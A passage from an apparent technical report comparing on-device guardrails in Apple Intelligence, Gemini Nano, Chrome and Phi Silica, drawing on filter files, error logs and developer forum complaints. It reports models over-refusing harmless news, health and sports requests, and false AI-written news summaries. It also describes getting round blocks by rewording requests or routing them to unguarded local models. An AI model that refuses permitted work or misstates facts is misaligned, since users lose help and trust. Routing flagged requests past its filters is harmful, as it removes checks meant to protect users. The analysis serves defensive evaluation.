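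The added training lowered the average score on four general tests from 75.2 to 74.3. This alignment tax is small, but Zhang and colleagues measured it on an 8-billion-parameter model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested a model with about 2 billion effective parameters and found that it gave no extra priority to rules in the system prompt, so a phone-sized model might not follow configs as reliably.

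There is also evidence that a policy in the prompt works less well than a guard trained to enforce it. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in AI agents that use tools. Attacks succeeded 40% to 44% less often with the trained guard than with only the policy in the agent's prompt, and the system rejected fewer harmless requests. But the agents had no CoSA-style training, and the guard was trained on the same families of policy it enforced.

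### Who should be able to change the rule

The safety of an editable policy depends on who edits it. If the clinic's developer gets tired of false blocks and deletes the entire drug category, an app with a lightly tuned generator might explain how to make methamphetamine. A safety-tuned generator would probably still refuse, because its refusals don't depend on the guard's settings. This is the best argument for fixed refusals, and it applies to honest mistakes as much as to deliberate misuse. However, the same refusals may also block the patient's question, and the clinic can't change them.

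Zhang and colleagues try to limit careless edits by having the model provider review each config and change it if necessary. End users can only use a model with an approved config. This works when the model runs on the provider's server, but the provider can't review the config when the weights are on a laptop and the developer writes the system prompt. A company like Apple could in principle review configs for its built-in model before approving an app, but it couldn't review them for every open model that a developer might package with an app.

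Control depends on who supplies the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that leaves the policy entirely to the developer, as Mistral's Shieldstral does. A developer who uses a model built into a phone gets the vendor's safety tuning and guardrails and can mostly add restrictions rather than remove them, though Apple offers one setting that is more permissive, which the next section covers. Users have the least control, which in the clinic's case seems right for a child but less so for an adult who wants frank information about a prescription.

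It makes sense to divide control according to how much a rule depends on context. Almost no phone app has a legitimate reason to explain how to build a chemical weapon, so a fixed refusal would block few legitimate uses and would protect against every developer's mistakes. The right answer to a question about oxycodone depends on the app, and the clinic knows its patients better than Apple, Google or Meta does. Training the generator to refuse only the first kind of request would keep most of the flexibility of a lightly tuned model. But the model can also learn to refuse harmless requests with similar wording, as Kim and Kim found with questions about stealing.

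### When a vendor changes the rule without notice

A vendor that can correct a guardrail for every phone at once can also break working apps. In a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer describes an App Store app that turns users' text into structured data with Apple's on-device model. After users complained that the feature no longer worked properly, the developer tested it and got a guardrail error on a request that would have succeeded a couple of weeks earlier. The trouble started around the release of iOS 26.5 and macOS 26.5.

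The reply advises developers who see false blocks to report them through Apple's feedback tool and include the instructions, prompts and tools involved. It doesn't say whether anything had changed. This is one developer's account, and the cause could have been a new guardrail, a new generator or something else in the update. The developer had no way to find out, since apps can't check the model's version.

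A developer who packages a guard with the app avoids this problem. The guard's weights, threshold and policy text stay the same until the developer changes them, and the developer can store every version of the policy alongside the code. If an edit to the clinic's drug rule starts blocking questions about insulin, restoring the old text fixes it. But nobody else will improve the guard, so if researchers find a new way around it, users remain exposed until the developer notices and ships an update.

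Zhou and colleagues' system also records each decision, with the rule that applied, the evidence and the outcome. The clinic could use such a record to see whether a word list, a guard or some other check had blocked the patient's question. To protect patients' privacy, the developer could keep these records only for a set of invented test requests, including harmless drug questions and illegal ones, and run the set on each beta version of the operating system. The clinic could not prevent a vendor's change this way, but it could discover the change before its patients did.

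## Apple Intelligence: trained models, guardrail models and filter lists

Apple uses almost every safeguard discussed so far. It safety-tunes the generator, checks text with guard models, and keeps override lists. These lists are files of words and patterns that the system rejects, removes or replaces regardless of the models' output. Apple's documents describe this design but give no measurements of how well it works. App developers have supplied some evidence, mostly in error messages and complaints.

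### The four layers in Apple's 2025 design

Apple describes the layers in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), its technical report on the previous generation of its models. It first filtered profanity and unsafe material out of the training data. It then added safety alignment in many languages during post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. This alignment is safety tuning, and it changes the weights that every feature shares.

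Apple's report gives few details about the safety part of this training, so it doesn't show how heavily Apple tuned the model to refuse. Apple used supervised examples and then reinforcement learning that updated all the weights, but the rewards it describes are for answers that people prefer and for correct mathematics and science. The report doesn't give the number of refusal examples or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses without a guard.

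The second layer is in the adapters, which attach to the shared model and run Apple Intelligence features. Apple includes safety data when it trains them. Training a model for a narrow task can weaken its refusals, and Fang and colleagues found that including safety examples in the task data made the result safer. App developers can also train adapters with a toolkit from Apple, but Apple's description of the toolkit doesn't mention safety data. A developer's adapter could therefore weaken the generator's refusals, which is one reason to keep a check outside the weights.

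Apple designed its guardrail models to intercept harmful prompts. It trained them with additional data in specific languages but kept a single multilingual adapter. In the Foundation Models framework, which apps use to access Apple's model, guardrails check the model's output as well as the prompt.

The override list is the last layer, and Apple presents it as a stopgap. When testers or users discover a new risk, Apple may add related terms to the list while it works on a fix for a later model. The effect of a listed term depends on the feature: a slur might trigger a warning in Writing Tools, which edits the user's own text, but stop Genmoji from drawing a custom emoji. None of the four layers is primarily a check on whether a statement is true, which matters for the mistaken notification summaries discussed later.

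### A taxonomy that includes controversial subjects

Apple bases its safety work on a harm taxonomy that had 6 categories and 58 subcategories in 2025. An earlier version had 12 categories and 51 subcategories, according to Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI*. Apple may have split or merged existing entries, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the taxonomy covers more harms.

The technical report names only three areas from the 2025 taxonomy: slurs and hate speech or symbols, controversial and sensitive topics, and algorithmic biases and stereotypes. The second is much broader than anything in Llama Guard's original list. Most political news is controversial, and most news about a death is sensitive, but neither is usually harmful to read. Apple says only that such content "should be handled with care", which could mean using a careful tone rather than blocking it. But a guard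 model that learned to flag the whole area would block a lot of ordinary journalism.

Apple tested the models with its own graders, outside graders and automatic grading, and compared them with other companies' models on sensitive summaries, questions and brainstorming tasks. It also had people try to provoke harmful output in each region. The report contains no results from these tests, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate or an alignment tax from it.

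Apple reports that compressing the on-device model from 16 bits per weight to 2, with adapters to recover some of the lost quality, lowered its MMLU score from 67.8 to 64.4 and its IFEval score from 85.1 to 82.3. Llama 3.2 3B lost a similar amount, four points, in mathematics after extra refusal training. Apple evidently accepts a loss of about this size to fit the model on a phone, and a similar loss from safety tuning would not be out of proportion.

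### What Apple disclosed about the third generation

In June 2026, Apple announced five third-generation models built with Google. Two of them run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and works only on Apple's most capable hardware. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answer to its predecessor's on 45.6% of text prompts, and the predecessor's on 23.3%.

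The announcement covers safety in one short paragraph. Apple still aligns the models in many languages after pretraining, uses guardrail models and has native speakers refine its adversarial testing. Apple reports "significant progress" on alignment with its principles but gives neither figures to support this nor the current size of the taxonomy. It promised updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report later that summer.

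In 2025, Apple described guardrail models with language-specific data and a multilingual adapter, while its 2026 announcement refers to "language-specific guardrail models". The new wording may mean that each language has a separate guard, in which case a phone could store only the ones its owner needs. That would be a sensible response to the weakness of small guards outside English, where the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did much worse than its larger version. But Apple may simply have shortened its description. The 2026 announcement also does not mention override lists or safety data for adapters, but it is so brief that the omission is little reason to think Apple has dropped them.

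### The filter files made public in July 2025

In July 2025, a developer published readable copies of the filter files that Apple Intelligence stores on devices. The files are organized by feature, such as suggested email replies, and by whether they apply to text entering or leaving a model. Some have versions for particular regions. Each file can contain the fields below, which are shown with invented examples.

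| Field | What happens when text matches | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The system blocks the whole text | Block a reply that contains a certain insult |
| Remove | The system deletes the match and keeps the rest | Delete a stray formatting mark |
| Replace | The system substitutes other text | Change "iphone" to "iPhone" |
| Regular-expression versions | The system does the same for any text that fits a pattern | Match both "color" and "colour" |

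A regular expression is a compact description of a set of strings. For example, the pattern `\bcolou?r\b` matches "color" and "colour" but not "colorful", because the `?` makes the "u" optional and each `\b` requires a word boundary. Patterns can catch variant spellings that a plain list would miss, but they ignore meaning. A pattern for a politician's surname also matches the name of anyone else who shares it.

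In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, one reader found that the American list for suggested email replies bans "white people" and "illegal immigrant". The Danish list bans the same expressions in Danish, but the reader didn't find terms more typical of Danish prejudice. The reader concluded that Apple's only goal was to avoid attention from the American media.

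Comparing two lists is not enough to support that conclusion. Apple's 2025 evaluations did not include Danish, so the Danish list may have been an early draft. The comparison does suggest that Apple, or a contractor, translated at least one list instead of writing it for the region. Apple's technical report describes a similar process for its test data, which Apple extended with machine translation and native speakers then refined.

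The two entries also show why Apple keeps separate lists for each feature. A suggested reply is optional, so Apple can discard one that mentions a racial group and the user loses almost nothing. The same rule in a summarizer would block articles about immigration or the census.

Another reader on Tildes, discussing the lists of slurs and insults that seemed to apply to image generation, pointed out that Apple needs such a list only if its model associates the listed words with some kind of image. Filtering requests leaves that association in the weights, where it could still affect images generated from requests that use none of the listed words.

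### Evidence of a small guard model in the error logs

The filter files contain exact rules, so a reader can work out what a given list will do to a given sentence. They contain very little information about the guardrail models, whose behavior depends on weights and thresholds that aren't in the word lists. A guard model may still block a sentence containing a word that is missing from every list. The files also don't show how often each rule applies, or whether a particular false block came from a rule or from a model.

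Error messages provide better clues. Developers posted logs in *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, in which the system fails to load a component named "instruct_300m.safety". The name suggests a 300-million-parameter language model trained to follow instructions and adapted for safety checks. Apple used a model of about that size, with 302 million parameters, while training its image encoder, but nothing in the logs connects the two.

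If the name does describe the size, the guard has about a tenth as many parameters as the generator. Its weights would take up 75 MB at 2 bits each or 150 MB at 4 bits, which adds 10% to 20% to the generator's 0.75 GB. That is far less than the 59% that the 440 MB Llama Guard would add. Judging by the HarmAug encoders of similar size, Apple would be saving a good deal of memory in return for what is probably a modest loss of accuracy in English. (Ilin and colleagues' guard, also from Apple, has 300 million parameters too, but there is no evidence that it's the one on the phone.)

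Another log in the thread shows a missing file whose name contains "safety_embedding_deny". The name suggests a check that compares the embedding of a request, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embeddings of forbidden texts. Such a check could catch paraphrases that a word list would miss. Apple doesn't appear to have described it in its technical report.

The same logs show that a missing safety component can cause harmless requests to fail. One developer asked the model to extract the time from "Go to gym at 7PM" and received an error stating that the prompt might contain sensitive or unsafe content. An Apple engineer replied that the device was missing files and called this a bug. Others saw the error only in the iPhone simulator on a Mac, not on a real phone. *guardrail error xcode 26* (2025) describes a similar case from August 2025, where the developer argued that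 the framework should have reported the model as unavailable instead.

In these cases the system fails closed, meaning it blocks a request it can't check. This is the safer choice, but the error is misleading. A developer who counted every such error as a misjudgment by the guard would overestimate its false positive rate.

### Two settings and two kinds of refusal

An app developer can choose between two guardrail settings for Apple's on-device model. The default setting checks all of the model's input and output. The other, called permissive content transformations, is for apps that rework text the user already has, for example by summarizing a news article or rephrasing a diary entry. Such text may be upsetting even when the request is harmless.

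The permissive setting works only when the app asks for plain text. If the app uses guided generation to get structured output, the default checks still apply. *Safety and Best Practices*, a developer's guide to the framework, cites Apple's documentation for this limit and confirms it with tests.

The framework can also return a guardrail violation error, when a check outside the generator blocks the text, or a refusal error, when the text passes the checks but the generator declines to answer. An Apple engineer explains in *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text* that the refusal error exists only in guided generation. In plain-text generation, the model refuses in ordinary text, such as "I cannot help with that request", which the app cannot reliably distinguish from an answer.

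| Setting | Output | If a guardrail flags the text | If the generator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Plain text | Error | Ordinary text |
| Default | Guided generation | Error | Error |
| Permissive | Plain text | Sensitive input alone causes no error | Ordinary text |
| Permissive | Guided generation | Error | Error |

The permissive setting stops the outside check from rejecting sensitive input in plain-text tasks, but the generator keeps its own safety tuning. An Apple employee was therefore partly right to say on the forum that the setting turns the guardrails off, and so is the guide's author, who insists that it doesn't disable safety.

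This makes the setting an accidental experiment on Apple's generator, since a developer who uses it can see what the model refuses without a guard. The developer who started the thread about refused summaries was building a news app. With the permissive setting, the guardrail errors stopped, but the model itself often declined. It refused one article over a political figure's influence on the Federal Reserve board, which it called unsafe, and another because the article was "biased and opinionated". (Apple's engineer warned that such explanations are not reliable, because the model makes them up in the same way as any other text.)

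Apple's model is therefore not a lightly tuned generator that depends on its guard. Some articles that failed in permissive mode worked with guided generation and the default guardrails, so the developer had to process much of the content twice. The two modes used different output formats and different checks, and either might explain why the results differed.

To combine structured output with the permissive setting, the guide suggests that the app describe the structure in the prompt, request JSON as plain text, and convert the reply in its own code. The author reports that this worked in all of several hundred test runs for an app about subjects such as grief and faith. The description takes up part of the context window, but this matters less than it used to. Sample code in Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows a window of 8,192 tokens, twice the earlier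 limit.

### False blocks reported by developers

The longest list of complaints is in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a forum thread that began during the iOS 26 beta in 2025. One developer wanted to summarize articles from mainstream outlets and found that the guardrails rejected any story about someone dying. Another was writing an offline assistant for campers, and more than half of the prompts failed, including questions about how to purify water and where to pitch a tent. A third imported a personal journal and got an error on an entry about a violent crime against a friend.

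In the clearest test in the thread, the third beta blocked "What is the capital of France?" and the same question about several other real countries, but answered it for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that the names of real countries had triggered a rule against political topics. By the fourth beta, the system answered for both real and fictional countries, so Apple could correct this kind of error quickly once it knew about it.

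Context can also fail to prevent a block. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a developer reports a block on a sentence describing *Murderbot*, a science-fiction series on Apple's television service. An Apple engineer in the thread advises developers to rephrase prompts or add detail, but the blocked sentence already included the context that it was about a series.

A year later, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* reported a guardrail error in the iOS 27 beta. The developer's app answers questions about professional snooker players. A tool fetches verified facts from the developer's server, and the model arranges them in components such as a player card or a rankings table. "Tell me about Judd Trump" produced the error, even though the instructions stated that all names were those of snooker players.

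The permissive setting fixed the problem for plain text, but the app needed guided generation to choose its components. The likely cause is the player's surname, which is also the American president's, although the error doesn't show whether a word pattern or a guard model was responsible. Rephrasing the question can't solve the problem because the request has to include the name. The developer suggested having the model return only a component type and a player's ID number and letting the app fill in the name, which would remove the name from the model's output but not from the user's question.

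The limit on guided generation has a more serious effect in the app one sec, which interrupts people when they open social media and asks them why they want to use it. Many of its users have attention disorders or struggle with their mental health. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer explains that the app asks the model for a structured answer on whether the user seems to be in deep distress, so it can show information about crisis support. The guardrails often block the user's message and the app gets no answer, so the safeguard stops the app from helping the users who most need help. The app could show the support information after every guardrail error, but some people whose messages were harmless would then see it too.

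These reports show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often, because people post on a support forum when something goes wrong. A claim that half of all prompts fail may rest on a few dozen attempts with unusual content. *Safety and Best Practices* gives slightly better evidence from an unnamed app for writing about trauma and grief, where about 60% of appropriate prompts got through at first. The permissive setting, together with examples of compassionate answers in the prompt, raised this to nearly 100%. This is one developer's own count, on subjects where a guard would be expected to do badly, and it doesn't show how many harmful requests the final version would allow.

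The same guide suggests retrying a blocked request with the sensitive words replaced, for example with "serious moral matter" instead of "mortal sin". Such a replacement hardly changes the meaning of the request, so if the retry succeeds, the guard must have been reacting mainly to the wording.

### Changes in iOS 26.4 and iOS 27

In the 2025 thread, Apple staff apologized for the false blocks and asked developers to send the prompts that caused them, along with their language and region, because the guardrails vary by locale. In its 2026 talk, Apple said it had adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and was improving them further in iOS 27. It did not give false-positive rates from before or after either change, or say whether the guardrails now miss more harmful text.

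Developers can't easily measure the effect of the guardrail change, because Apple replaced the generator at the same time. *SystemLanguageModel*, Apple's reference page for the on-device model, lists separate versions for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0. If an app saw fewer blocked responses after the 26.4 update, the new guardrails may have allowed more text, or the new generator may have written text that the old guardrails would also have allowed.

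*Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* reports that requests that had worked began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple's list shows no new generator for that release, so a change in the guardrails, or a fault in their files, is a more likely cause. The developer was using guided generation, where the permissive setting has no effect. Apple's troubleshooting advice shows that a device can download missing safety files after the user turns on Siri and Apple Intelligence. Apple may therefore be able to update those files without an operating system update, which would let it respond to new risks faster but make sudden changes in an app's behavior harder to explain.

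Reports from the iOS 27 beta suggest that some false refusals have moved from the guard to the generator. The developer of a health app reports in *Foundation Models* that requests to summarize the user's own data pass the guardrail, but the new model refuses them when the instructions contain terms such as "progesterone", "glucose" and "diabetes". The developer of a journaling app reports the same behavior. If this persisted after the beta, adjusting the guardrails would not help these apps.

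A developer using Apple's server models on iOS 27 reported frequent guardrail errors when analyzing harmless songs, with identical requests sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. An output check could cause this even if the guard were consistent, because the generator may choose different words each time. Suppose 30% of the generator's answers to a request contain a phrase that the guard flags. A developer would have a 70% chance of missing the problem with one test and about a 3% chance with ten. Apple's new Evaluations framework, which measures the quality of AI features over many runs, could help developers find such cases before their users do.

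### Other local models in the same framework

Until 2026, Apple's framework gave apps access only to Apple's own on-device model. In iOS 27, it accepts almost any language model for which someone has written an adapter program. Apple is releasing two such programs for local models as open source. One uses Apple's Core AI software to run a model that the developer packages with the app (CodeWithChris, *What Is Apple's LanguageModel Protocol?*). The other uses MLX, Apple's library for running models on its chips. Anthropic and Google are providing packages for their server models.

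In its talk, Apple says that a developer switches models by importing a package, naming the model and starting a session, and that "Everything downstream stays the same." That is true of the code that sends prompts and displays answers but may not be true of the safeguards. Neither the talk nor the *SystemLanguageModel* page states whether Apple's guardrails also check the other local models.

Apple's documentation suggests that its guardrails don't apply to other models packaged for its framework. The developer chooses a guardrail setting when creating Apple's model, not when starting a session, and the setting is defined as part of Apple's model class. *Add MLXFoundationModels* (ctymoszek) lists chat, tool use and guided generation as the features of a proposed MLX adapter program and doesn't mention guardrails. This evidence is indirect, since Apple could still run a check inside the shared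 session. A developer could test this by sending an MLX model a prompt that the default guardrails reliably block, using the same framework, and seeing whether the same error comes back. Until such a test shows otherwise, it's safer to assume that a packaged model has no guard unless the developer adds one.

The answer matters most for a lightly tuned open model. If Apple's guardrails don't apply to it, replacing Apple's model with it removes the safety tuning, the guard models and the override lists, while the rest of the app looks the same. The app would have only the safeguards its developer added.

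False blocks give developers a reason to make this switch. The developer whose journal entry about a crime was blocked considered catching the guardrail error and sending the text to a downloaded model instead. This would be reasonable for that entry, but the app would also forward correctly blocked requests, so the model with the fewest safeguards would receive the requests that Apple's guardrails had flagged as most dangerous. A guard that blocks too much can therefore make an app less safe than a more permissive guard that the developer is willing to keep.

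## Filters supplied with Gemini Nano and Windows models

Android and Windows also include language models that apps can share, and Google and Microsoft supply filters with these models. Google's public description of the Android filters is only a few sentences long. Microsoft explains which settings a developer can change, but not how accurate its filters are.

### How an Android app reaches Gemini Nano

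An Android app uses Gemini Nano through ML Kit, Google's library of machine-learning functions, which passes the app's requests to AICore, the system service that holds the model. *Gemini Nano on device*, a talk by two Google employees (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026), puts the size of the models that Google ships at 3 to 4 GB. All apps share one copy, so neither the model nor its filters add to an app's download size.

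Google's main documentation page, *Gemini Nano*, shows that AICore first checks the input, then applies the feature's settings, runs the model with any adapter, and checks the output before the app receives it. Zhang and Couque describe these input and output checks as the last of three protections. The first is safety training, which all Gemini models receive, and the second is the safety data that Google, like Apple, adds when it trains an adapter.

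The second protection may not cover every request. ML Kit's summarizing, proofreading and rewriting tools each have their own adapter, according to InfoQ (2025). But in October 2025, *ML Kit's Prompt API* (Chang, Yan and Li, 2025) introduced a tool that also lets apps send their own prompts. Google describes this tool as direct access to the foundation model. If it uses no adapter, apps that use it have only the base model's training and the filters, even though free-form prompts are the hardest to predict.

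AICore also limits how much an app can use the model. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, AICore returns an error if the app sends too many requests in a short time, exceeds a longer-term battery quota or runs in the background. These limits protect the battery and also slow down anyone who uses an app to try thousands of phrasings of a harmful request.

### Whether filtering costs nothing

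Zhang and Couque write that the filters help to stop unsafe content "without any loss in quality", but they give no figures. If they mean only the quality of the answers that pass, the claim is true of any guard. They could also mean that users lose nothing, but then the filters would have to never block safe content, and no guard described so far comes close to that.

Google's advice on its open models contradicts the stronger reading. Google strongly recommends that developers use safety classifiers with these models, but warns that the classifiers will block some harmless content, miss some harmful content, and can leave the user with no answer. Nothing suggests that the filters in AICore avoid these problems.

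The size of the loss depends on the filters' false positive rate, which Google has not published. Gaymond estimates that people use such features perhaps 10 to 20 times a day. If the filters wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, these users would see a false block every 5 to 10 days. At 0.1%, they would see one every 50 to 100 days, and few would notice.

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), by two Google employees, proposes a standard for claims of this sort. It rates the privacy controls of on-device AI from 0 to 3, using the companies' public documents. A control that a company asserts but outsiders can't inspect gets at most 1 ("nominal"). A 3 requires evidence of enforcement, including tests designed to make the control fail and repeat tests after updates. The paper does not rate content filters, but by the same standard AICore's would get no more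 than a 1.

### Gemini Nano 4

The phone determines which version of Gemini Nano an app gets. The Pixel 9 runs the second version and the Pixel 10 runs the third. Chang, Huang and Yan (2025) announced the third version in August 2025 in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*. In April 2026, Google said that the fourth would build on two of its open models, Gemma 4 E2B and the larger E4B. Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reports that by late August, Google listed seven phones with Gemini Nano 4: the four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables. A setting for trying preview versions reached the Pixel 11 in November, according to 石井 (2026) in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*.

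Unlike an app using Apple's model, an Android app can look up which version of the model it is running on. But the version name identifies only the base model, and Google does not describe a way to check whether the filters have changed. In early December 2026, its documentation still referred readers for more detail to Zhang and Couque's post from October 2024, which predates the Pixel 10 and Pixel 11 versions.

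The faster version of Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 E2B. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, rules given to E2B had no extra authority when placed in the system prompt. Google planned to add system prompts to ML Kit during the preview. The finding may not apply exactly, because Google optimizes the model further for phones, but a developer shouldn't count on a system prompt to enforce a safety rule on that version.

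Google also suggests using the model itself as a filter, and provides a sample prompt for having Gemma 4 check whether a comment breaks community guidelines on profanity, derogatory language or hate speech. This would need no second model, but Google gives no accuracy figures for it. Elesedy and colleagues found that two small Llama models flagged most harmless text when given a similar prompt.

### What Google's terms leave to the developer

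The ML Kit overview states that developers are "solely responsible for the safety" of their apps. However, Google chose the filters and describes no way to adjust them, and its *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) forbid developers to bypass the safety features or reverse engineer any component. When the filters wrongly block a request, the developer can change the prompt or the design of the app, but even retrying the request with milder words, as one guide to Apple's framework suggests, might count as an attempt to bypass the filters.

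The terms also bar developers from using these tools in apps that people under 18 are likely to use, in clinical practice, or to give medical advice. The clinic that wanted to answer questions about diazepam and oxycodone would almost certainly have to use another model. These exclusions keep Gemini Nano out of some of the settings where a wrong answer or a false block would do the most harm. They reduce the need for adjustable filters but don't remove it, because journaling apps for adults are allowed and their users may well write about abuse or suicide.

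Google gives developers more control over the filters on its server models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information, and filters with adjustable thresholds for other harms. For phones without Gemini Nano, Google recommends a tool that sends requests to a server model. The same app could therefore block a request on one phone and answer it on another.

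### Open Gemma weights without AICore

A developer who wants control over the filters can package an open model with the app and run it with LiteRT-LM, Google's software for custom models. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the AI processor in Pixel phones in July 2026. An app that runs its own model doesn't go through AICore, so the developer has to supply any guard, such as Google's ShieldGemma or one of the smaller, newer guard models.

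The developer then controls the categories and thresholds but also has to deliver the model and any guard to the phone. Gaymond says even the smallest useful models take up about 1 GB, and an app needs "an absolutely killer feature" to justify such a download. A guard the size of Meta's compressed Llama Guard would add another 440 MB. Leaving the guard out would make the app smaller and faster and would end the false blocks, and nothing in the software prevents a developer from doing so.

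Google hasn't published how often AICore blocks harmless requests. To estimate this, a researcher could send the same harmless prompts to Gemma 4 E2B without a guard and to the fast version of Gemini Nano 4. The prompts that only Gemini Nano failed to answer would give a rough estimate of AICore's false blocks, although differences between the models would account for some of them.

### Microsoft's severity levels

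Phi Silica is a small language model that Microsoft supplies with Windows. Microsoft designed it for PCs with a dedicated AI chip and has since extended it to some PCs that run it on a graphics processor. Apps use it through the Windows AI APIs, which check both the prompt and the response by default.

Microsoft lists four categories for this moderation: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The classifier gives the text a severity level in each category. Developers can set the highest level they will accept, separately for each category and for prompts and responses. The "low" setting allows only levels 0 and 1. Microsoft describes the default, "medium", as allowing levels 0 to 3 in one sentence and as blocking level 3 and above in another. The same page lists the "high" setting as unavailable but uses it in sample code. Developers would have to test text near the boundary to find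 out whether the default allows level 3.

Windows allows separate limits for prompts and responses, which solves a problem that Apple's framework leaves open. The developer of the app one sec wanted to detect users in distress, but Apple's guardrails often blocked those users' messages. On Windows, such an app could set the self-harm limit to medium for prompts and low for responses, so that users could write about dark thoughts while the filter held replies to a stricter standard. Microsoft would still block the most severe messages.

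Severity levels could also help keep filters from blocking news. Microsoft says its Windows moderation works much like Azure AI Content Safety, its server product. The *Transparency Note* for that product assigns level 0, defined as safe, to text that uses violent or sexual terms in a general or journalistic way. By that definition, a report of a murder should pass even the low setting, whereas developers found that Apple's default guardrails rejected news stories about deaths. However, Microsoft has not shown that the filter on a PC applies the definition as accurately as the one on its servers.

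Microsoft is more open than Google about its filter's weaknesses. In its description of Phi Silica, Microsoft warns that the filter may block text that only resembles a sensitive topic, and advises developers to test for over-blocking. It also explains that streaming a response adds a modest delay because the safety checks run more often. But Microsoft has released no evaluation results for the model. It lists the filters and Windows security as safety measures and doesn't describe any refusal training, so the document doesn't show how Phi Silica would respond to a harmful prompt that got past the filter.

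Microsoft states in a separate note that moderation behaves identically on both kinds of PC, and that the filters "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk of jailbreaks. It recommends stricter settings for apps that minors use, a way for users to report bad output, and a switch to turn the feature off quickly. It also suggests monitoring how often the filter blocks something. The count could reveal a sudden change after an update without recording anyone's text, but it couldn't show whether the blocks were correct.

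### The safety model in Chrome's source code

Chrome on desktop has its own copy of Gemini Nano. Extensions got access first, and *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026) announced access for ordinary websites in Chrome 148. Google's guide for web developers, *The Prompt API* (2025), tells them to acknowledge a policy on prohibited uses but describes no content filter.

The browser's public source code gives more detail. A file from Chromium (2023), the open-source project behind Chrome, defines the configuration for a separate text safety model. The model scores text in each category, and Chrome filters the text if any score reaches that category's threshold. Each browser feature can have its own thresholds. The file lists toxicity, sexual content and health as example categories, but it doesn't give the thresholds or show which categories apply to websites' prompts.

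The configuration can include checks on the request, on the raw output, and on the request and finished response together. It also covers partial responses. If a feature requires at least 20 tokens before the first check and 10 more before each later one, Chrome would check a 100-token answer up to nine times. When a partial answer fails, one option is to hold the text back instead of canceling the response, and release it if the longer version passes. This suits an answer that looks dangerous halfway through a sentence but ends as a warning. Chromium's *Do a separate safety eval for complete response* explains that the complete response gets its own check because its thresholds may differ from those for partial text.

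Chrome can also block text because of its language. The configuration can list permitted languages and require a minimum confidence that the text is in one of them. This check makes sense if Google has tested the safety model in only a few languages, but it has blocked harmless output. In Chrome Built-in AI Early Preview Program Discussions (2024), two developers reported an error stating that the model had tried to write in an "untested language". One had asked the model for JSON and the other for a list of names and descriptions separated by vertical bars. Text of this kind contains few complete sentences, which probably made its language hard to detect. Chrome's code now lets a feature ignore the language result.

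Web developers can't assume that every browser and device has the same filters. Microsoft's Edge browser will offer the same programming interface with a different model, and Google is building an Android version of Chrome that uses the phone's own model. A prompt that works on a laptop may therefore fail on a phone, even with identical website code.

### What the vendors disclose

Apple, Google and Microsoft have not published false positive rates or miss rates for their on-device filters, but they differ in what they disclose about the filters' design.

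| System | Classifier | Categories | Developer's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's framework | Guardrail models, with no size given | 6 categories and 58 subcategories in 2025, mostly unnamed | A default setting and a permissive one for plain text |
| Gemini Nano in AICore | Unnamed "safety filters" | Not listed | None described |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | A separate text safety model | A few examples in the source code | None described for websites |
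| Phi Silica on Windows | A classifier similar to Azure AI Content Safety | 4, each with a definition | Limits by category for prompts and responses, below a fixed ceiling |

Microsoft gives developers the most control, but its four categories cover less than most guard models' lists and don't mention drugs or hacking. On any of these systems, developers have to measure false blocks themselves. If a filter blocks none of 300 typical harmless prompts, its false positive rate on such prompts is probably below 1% (a common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of tests). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts with no blocks, and on Android the test app has to stay on screen and within AICore's quotas throughout.

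## Behaviors that harm categories do not cover

The filters that Apple, Google and Microsoft supply all look for categories of harm, such as hate or self-harm. Many bad answers fit none of these categories. A summary can reverse the meaning of an email, a tutor can praise a student's wrong answer, and an assistant can make a booking for the wrong day, all without using harmful language.

A guard leaves the generator's writing unchanged. This preserves capability, but it also means that even a better classifier can't make the generator's answers truthful, tactful or candid about gaps in its knowledge. At best, a guard can withhold a bad answer, and only if it can detect that the answer is bad.

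### Apple's mistaken news summaries

In December 2024, some iPhone users saw a summary under the BBC's name that falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The summary came from an Apple Intelligence feature that condenses notifications into a line or two. The BBC complained that month. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple didn't respond until January 2025, when it promised an update to clarify that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought a label was not enough. Later that month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with the test version of iOS 18.3, and italicized summaries from other apps.

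Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two other mistakes that appeared under the BBC's logo. One alert announced that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet taken place, and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Willison (2024) describes a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister that became "Netanyahu arrested".

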